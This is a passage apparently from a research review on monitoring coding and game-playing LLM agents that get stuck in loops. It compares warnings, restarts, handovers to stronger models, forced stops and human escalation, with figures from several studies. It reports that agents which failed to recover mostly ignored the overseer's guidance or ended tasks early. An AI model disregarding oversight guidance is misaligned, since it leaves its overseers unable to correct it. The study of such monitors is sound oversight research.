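| Response | Agent and tasks | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from another model | Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 48.2% | 52.4% |
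| Advice from another model | Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 66.6% | 63.4% |
| Restart from scratch | Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old edits available | Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 66.6% | 71.8% |
| Two steps by a stronger model | Jev, map game | 39.0% | 99.1% |
| Supervision by a stronger model | Desktop agent | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| Forced stop | Desktop agent | 80.3% | 72.3% |

The fairest comparisons are between rows for the same agent. Only the handover in the map game responds specifically to repetition, while the restarts, supervision and stops respond to general predictions of failure.

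### Warnings in deployed coding agents

The largest body of evidence on warnings comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use at Meta. It reports loops in 5.2% of 42,920 runs. The Wink system has a language model check the agent's record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If the model finds a loop or another misbehavior, the system adds guidance to the agent's input, such as an instruction to reuse a file's contents instead of reading it again.

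After a single intervention, 90.9% of agents recovered, compared with 79.1% in runs with several interventions. For reasoning problems, which include loops, the rates were 94.3% and 73.8%.

In these figures, an agent counts as recovered if a language model judged that it made clear progress in the next 15 steps without repeating the misbehavior, even if it never finished the task. Some agents would have recovered without the guidance, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where it arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

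Comparisons with unwarned agents show smaller effects. In one experiment, checks found misbehavior 18.6% of the time when Wink only monitored the agent and 15.1% when it also intervened. In a separate 15-day trial, sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Those averages include sessions that never needed a warning, so the effect on sessions that did was probably larger.

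When agents failed to recover, they most often ignored the guidance (37% of the cases reviewed) or ended the task too early (22%). In a much smaller sample, *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, stopped 12 of 14 loops with a reminder.

More advice doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detailed advice from Claude Sonnet 4 helped the weaker coding agent and hurt the stronger one. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced a standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The most effective message in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) contained only the name of the failed check. For attempt 5, an overseer could likewise state that two earlier guards left the test result unchanged, without suggesting what to try next.

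### Redirecting the agent with a restart

An agent that ignores a warning may do better without the history that led to its mistakes. Wang and colleagues stop a run when a small monitor predicts failure, then start the same model again with a fresh budget. The restarted model can inspect the old run's edits and apply or discard them.

Keeping the edits mattered most when the alarm was false. Among runs that would have succeeded if left alone, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the edits were kept. But keeping the edits used 44% more tokens than running each task once, while restarting from scratch used 18% more.

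In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) help explain why restarting from scratch achieves so little. They used 147,002 coding runs to test whether the early part of a run predicts its outcome. It helped a little in identifying hard tasks, but when they compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUC after 20,000 tokens was 0.50, no better than guessing. A monitor that relies on the early part of a run therefore restarts agents on hard tasks, where the new attempt faces the same difficulty with less budget left. When the old and new attempts had to share one budget, letting the agent continue succeeded more often and used less of that budget in 216 of 224 settings.

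Repetition takes time to appear, so a detector that waits for it might do better than these early predictions. In the main set of runs, the AUC rose to 0.56 by 60,000 tokens, but restarting at that point throws away more work.

Jain and Vedam show that the benefit of restarting a run depends heavily on the new attempt's chance of success. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm correctly classifies 90% of the runs that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. If a new attempt succeeds with probability p, restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by 0.5p − 0.05. Restarting therefore lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if p is 0 and raises it by 35 if p is 0.8. If an agent repeats itself because the task is beyond its ability, p is close to 0, however accurately the overseer detects the repetition.

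### Handing over to a stronger model

Switching to a stronger model can raise the chance that the next attempt works. Yu and colleagues' system, LoopRoute, does this for Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks from a list of possible actions without writing out any reasoning. LoopRoute records each action with the visible state, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, LoopRoute blocks the action and has a stronger language model take the next two steps before Jev resumes.

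Repetition was a far better sign of trouble in the map game than in the coding runs. Jev alone solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action three times in the same state, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. Such repetition therefore meant a 95% chance of failure, enough to justify even a forced stop at the invented costs. The game offers a limited list of actions, and the visible state captures most of what matters, so repeating an action in the same state is close to an endless loop in an ordinary program.

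Preventing repeats did not ensure that agents solved their tasks. When LoopRoute's designers made Jev take its next-best action, excess repeats fell from 5,462 to 42, but Jev solved only 62% of the tasks. With brief help from the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Jev made more excess repeats (282) but solved 97%. DeLoop's call blocker also stopped repeats without greatly increasing the number of tasks solved.

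The timing of help mattered too. Jev solved 99% of the map tasks when another model, GLM-5.3, stepped in after repetition, compared with 74% when it gave a similar amount of help at random moments. Part of that gap may come from the length of each handover, because GLM-5.3 took only one step at a time when it stepped in at random.

Handing over control after an agent starts looping can be too late. In a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 tasks when it made every decision, but only 83 when it took over from Jev after Jev repeated itself. In all 17 failures, Jev had already done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient. An overseer would need a separate check before such actions.

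Kumar and colleagues tested a similar handover on their desktop agent. They reran 70 failed tasks and let Claude Opus 5 correct the agent or make it plan again after a CURA alarm. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Having Claude Opus 5 plan all 70 tasks from the start also rescued 23. The researchers note that chance differences between runs could account for about 13 of the recoveries in each group. Supervision also did harm, as 8 of 46 successful runs that CURA had flagged failed when rerun with the same supervision.

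### Stopping, and when to escalate

Agents seldom stop on their own when they should. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 82% of failed recoveries continued without progress. Forcing a stop saves that effort, but it also ends any run that the overseer wrongly judges to be stuck. Stopping Kumar and colleagues' agent at every alarm saved 28% of the tokens but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 percentage points.

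An overseer can gather more evidence by warning first, as TokenEconomizer does when it redirects an agent before stopping it. Suppose an alarm means a 61% chance that the agent is stuck, a warning fails to free half of stuck agents, and 10% of the others set off a second alarm anyway. After a second alarm, the chance that the agent is stuck is

(0.61 × 0.5) ÷ (0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.1) = 89%

That is above the 80% threshold for a forced stop. But if 30% of the agents that aren't stuck set off a second alarm, the result is only 72%. Meta's data are a reason for caution, since most agents there recovered even in runs that needed several interventions.

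The overseer can ask a person as a middle step between warning the agent and stopping it. When OpenDev pauses an agent over a repeated call, the user can choose "Allow" or "Break". Bui explains that "Allow" lets the call run once before the detector becomes active again, and "Break" sends the agent guidance and lets it continue. A mistaken pause then takes a moment of the user's attention instead of ending the run, provided that someone is there to answer.
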